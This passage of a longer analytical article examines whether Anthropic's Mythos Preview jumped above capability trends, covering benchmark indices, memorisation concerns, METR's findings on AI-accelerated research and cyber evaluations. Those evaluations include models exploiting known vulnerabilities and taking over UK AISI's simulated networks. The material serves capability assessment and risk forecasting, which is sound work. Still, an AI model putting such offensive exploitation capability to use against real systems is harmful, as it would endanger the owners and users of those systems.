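They may also be too narrow. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks, and used the spread of the results. If a model's score were a simple average over $n$ independent benchmarks with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averages over such subsets would have a standard deviation of

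$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{0.8\,n}}\,\sqrt{1-0.8} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is roughly half the true standard error, because any two of the subsets share most of their benchmarks. The factor of two is only a rough estimate, because the AECI isn't a simple average.

Anthropic checked whether the ratio held when it left out groups of benchmarks or models. It also refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It remained most unsure about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

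None of these checks can distinguish a one-time jump in performance from a change in the rate of improvement, and Anthropic said in April that it didn't know whether the new trend would continue.

### Against the whole industry's trend

Anthropic's chart compares Mythos Preview only with other Anthropic models. *How good is Mythos?* interprets the chart as showing a lead of 5 to 7 months, then estimates the model's score on Epoch AI's public index and compares that score with the trend for all developers.

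| How the score was estimated | Public ECI | Months ahead of the industry trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| From published results on Epoch AI's benchmarks | 160.35 | about 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| With SWE-Bench Pro replacing SWE-bench Verified, and a few additions | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| By converting the AECI score to the public scale | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

The lead is smaller for two reasons. Opus 4.6 scores 155.2 on the public index, so Mythos Preview gained 5 or 6 points over it there, compared with about 8 on Anthropic's index. The industry's best models were also a harder standard than Anthropic's own earlier models, because a company can rise above its own trend just by catching up with its competitors.

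The writer Ramez Naam had also claimed that the jump looks smaller on the public scale. His calculation may contain mistakes, because he used a Claude Opus model for the conversion and his chart's score for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, differs from the published one. The jump also looks smaller in the table's estimates, which don't rely on his work.

The lead also varies greatly between benchmarks. It is largest on SWE-bench Verified, where Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent, ten months ahead of the trend. But OpenAI had found many faulty problems in that test, and signs that models had memorised repairs. To reach that score, Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty.

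On SWE-Bench Pro, the lead was about three months. Anthropic had an AI judge estimate the probability that the model had memorised each solution, and concluded that memorisation wasn't the main reason for the improvement. But *How good is Mythos?* reads the judge's median estimate as 42 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro and 35 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, even though SWE-Bench Pro's creators had designed it to resist leaks. Either SWE-Bench Pro's solutions had leaked more than people thought, or the judge's estimates are unreliable.

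Mythos Preview was one to two months ahead of trend on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic subjects, and on trend on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. It scored 82 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, below the 82.7 per cent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within a month of the announcement.

In one test described in the system card, outside testers gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, which it couldn't have memorised. The solution depended on five main insights. The model found four of them, while Opus 4.6 had found two. From trials on a simplified version of the problem, the testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and apply the insights the model found. This is good evidence that the improvement extends to new work, but it comes from a single problem with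 quick feedback and a clear measure of success.

### Seven months ahead or less than one

Estimates of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend differ most in cybersecurity, which was the reason for withholding the model. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had estimated a lead of 0.75 months, with 2.6 months at the optimistic end of its range.

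Part of the difference comes from the version tested. Anthropic had let some outsiders test an early checkpoint before it gave project partners a stronger version in April. According to Epoch AI, the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the April version was much better at exploiting software weaknesses. People who saw no difference between the two companies' models were often looking at results for the early checkpoint.

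This probably applies to much of the May estimate, which used results from Microsoft and from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Epoch AI labels the Microsoft result as coming from the early checkpoint. The UK AISI results seem to come from it too. In May no model had completed Cooling Tower, the harder of UK AISI's two simulated networks, but UK AISI later reported that the April version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

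The size of the estimated jump also depends on which tests are included. The May estimate used UK AISI's short challenges, its easier simulated network, Microsoft's test of cyber defence and CyberGym, a set of 1,507 past software vulnerabilities. Its author considered CyberGym the strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview's score of 83.1 per cent was almost exactly on trend and barely above GPT-5.5's 81.8.

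Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models are near the highest score the test allows. About 5 per cent of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right vulnerability, which implies a ceiling of 95 per cent, but Epoch AI suspects that the real ceiling is lower. A low ceiling can make a large difference in ability look small. If the ceiling were 85 per cent, Mythos Preview would have solved 97.8 per cent of the solvable items and GPT-5.5 96.2 per cent. On the logistic scale that Epoch AI uses, the gap between them would be six times as large as with a ceiling of 100 per cent.

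Epoch AI could also use two newer tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, that were still hard for the best models. Most of the 7-month lead comes from these two tests, together with UK AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's own SCONE-Bench, on which Mythos Preview reached 100 per cent. ExploitGym's creators estimate that models can fully exploit only 60 to 70 per cent of its 898 items, so Epoch AI set its maximum score at 65 per cent and found that any maximum of 50 per cent or more gave similar results.

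The two analyses also combine benchmarks differently. The May estimate uses the median lead across tests, which doesn't reflect the size of the largest leads. If a model were 0, 0, 1, 2 and 9 months ahead on five tests, the median would be 1 month and the average 2.4. Using the median limits the effect of a single faulty test, but it also hides a real jump that appears on only a minority of tests.

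Epoch AI's estimate is therefore better evidence about the model that Anthropic's partners received. Its weakness is that many of the newer items are real past vulnerabilities. Descriptions of some of them may be in a recent model's training data but not in the training data of the older models that define the trend.

### Results on private networks

UK AISI's simulated networks are less open to this objection because they are private. A model has to carry out a long series of steps to take over the whole network. In the tests available in May, Mythos Preview completed the easier network, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 2. No earlier model had completed it.

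Counting only complete successes makes the change look more sudden than it was, as counting only exact answers does in arithmetic. The network has 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt. By the average number of steps, Mythos Preview was only slightly above the trend, and GPT-5.5 was almost exactly level with it.

The later result on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of a difference between the companies' models, since every other model failed all ten of its attempts. But the test is still small. If the April version of Mythos Preview and one competitor were equally good and had three successes between them in 20 attempts, Mythos Preview would have all three about 11 per cent of the time.

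*How good is Mythos?* notes that GPT-5.5 costs four to five times less per token, so it might do better than Mythos Preview if the same amount of money were spent on each. UK AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, because its test networks have no active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

### Finding weaknesses and exploiting them

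Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index measure how well a model exploits known weaknesses. Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding unknown ones, but the evidence for that is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 major organisations and found that they were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

Spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic had offered the partners in Project Glasswing up to $100 million in free use of its models, and OpenAI had a similar programme. If a company searches ten times as much code as before, it will find more weaknesses even with an old model. To separate the effect of the model from that of the budget, researchers would have to run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same code with the same budget.

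The closest thing to such a comparison comes from curl, a widely used program whose maintainers had already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one new low-severity weakness in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. But curl is only one project, and it is unusually well tested, so there may have been little left to find.

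Partners were more enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as capable as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of weakness. But these organisations received free access, and they didn't compare models on equal terms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that the new model improves mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which weaknesses matter.

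### GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7

The claim that a new period of faster progress had begun would be stronger if other models had made the same jump. GPT-5.5 partly did so in cybersecurity, where it was about 3 months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 5 months. Two companies had moved above the old trend within weeks of each other, which suggests that the jump was not entirely specific to Anthropic. GPT-5.5's interval overlaps with Mythos Preview's, so the data don't firmly establish that Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend.

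Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, showed no comparable jump in general ability. It was 1.0 point above the company's old line, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7 also didn't change the slope ratio, because Anthropic's calculation uses only models that set a record.

The two models may differ in size. dprkay (2026) treats Mythos as a new family larger than Opus in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. If so, Anthropic may have gained several months of progress at once by introducing a larger model, which would be a change of level. The result for Opus 4.7 fits that explanation, but Opus 4.7 came out only nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon for work done with Mythos Preview to have improved it much.

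### Where later models fell

The first successors to Mythos Preview didn't settle the question. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better at cyber tasks. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete long simulated operations, it scored 36.7 per cent, compared with 29.2 for Mythos Preview and 16.6 for the newer but less capable Opus 4.8.

Stronger evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff, so they could include models the public had never seen. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

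With these models included, METR found that scores on the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard on AI, reads the slopes from METR's chart as about 15 points a year before the break and about 29 after it. This nearly matches Anthropic's April result with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5. The estimate of 67 points a year, which depended almost entirely on one new model, was far too high.

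The new slope also means the gap to the old line kept growing. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line in April, half a year after METR's breakpoint. At 14 extra points a year, the gap would be 7 points after six months and 14 after twelve. A one-time gain would have left the gap at about 6 points. The slopes come from slightly different versions of the index, but that would not easily explain such a large difference between them.

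*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, makes the same point about the data. With public models alone, one could still argue that the only change was a single step at Mythos Preview. With the internal models included, that explanation no longer fits, but a step combined with a change of slope does. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that the scores match a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

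The difference between public and internal data may also explain why Anthropic's estimate was lower. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of 1.7, and that METR attributes its higher figure to the newer, unreleased models. A chart that dated internal models by their training and public models by their release would exaggerate the recent pace, because a company finishes training a model weeks or months before releasing it.

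METR's uncertainty was wider than its confidence interval. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

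When METR added other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4, according to Globaia. A similar comparison in May had also lowered the figure for Mythos Preview. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic may have been behind its competitors in 2025, in which case part of its fast progress was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make their progress since then look slower than it was.

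The public index gives a rough check. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150 points, and Globaia reports a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is about 19 points a year, compared with the 15.5 Epoch AI measured after April 2024. The whole industry may therefore have sped up somewhat, but by much less than Anthropic's internal models. A calculation that ends on a new record tends to overstate the pace, because it stops just after a rise.

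METR's work is hard to check because, as METR discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the findings harder to verify and also wrote that many of them matched his own view.

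METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Whether AI caused the faster pace

The cause of the jump matters for forecasting because a larger model gives a company one gain, while AI that speeds up research could help with every later model. In April, Anthropic attributed the advances behind Mythos Preview to human researchers, who had worked with earlier, weaker models. It also reported that several discoveries by Mythos Preview, at first claimed to be major, had turned out to be smaller.

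Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace would require productivity of about 40 times the level without AI.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that making the researchers four times as productive would speed up progress by about 1.75 times, which is much closer to two. If progress speeds up by $u^{e}$ when researchers become $u$ times as productive, Anthropic's figures imply that $e$ is about 0.19, and Greenblatt's imply that it is about 0.40.

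| Productivity of researchers | Speed of progress if $e$ = 0.19 | Speed of progress if $e$ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 40 times | 2.0 times | 4.4 times |

The second row is relevant because the average staff answer in October was about 12 for the best internal model. METR considers such answers very weak evidence, since people gave them quickly in informal polls and one person's higher productivity doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

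METR nevertheless estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. This is consistent with what Anthropic wrote in April, because METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the trend first steepened. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
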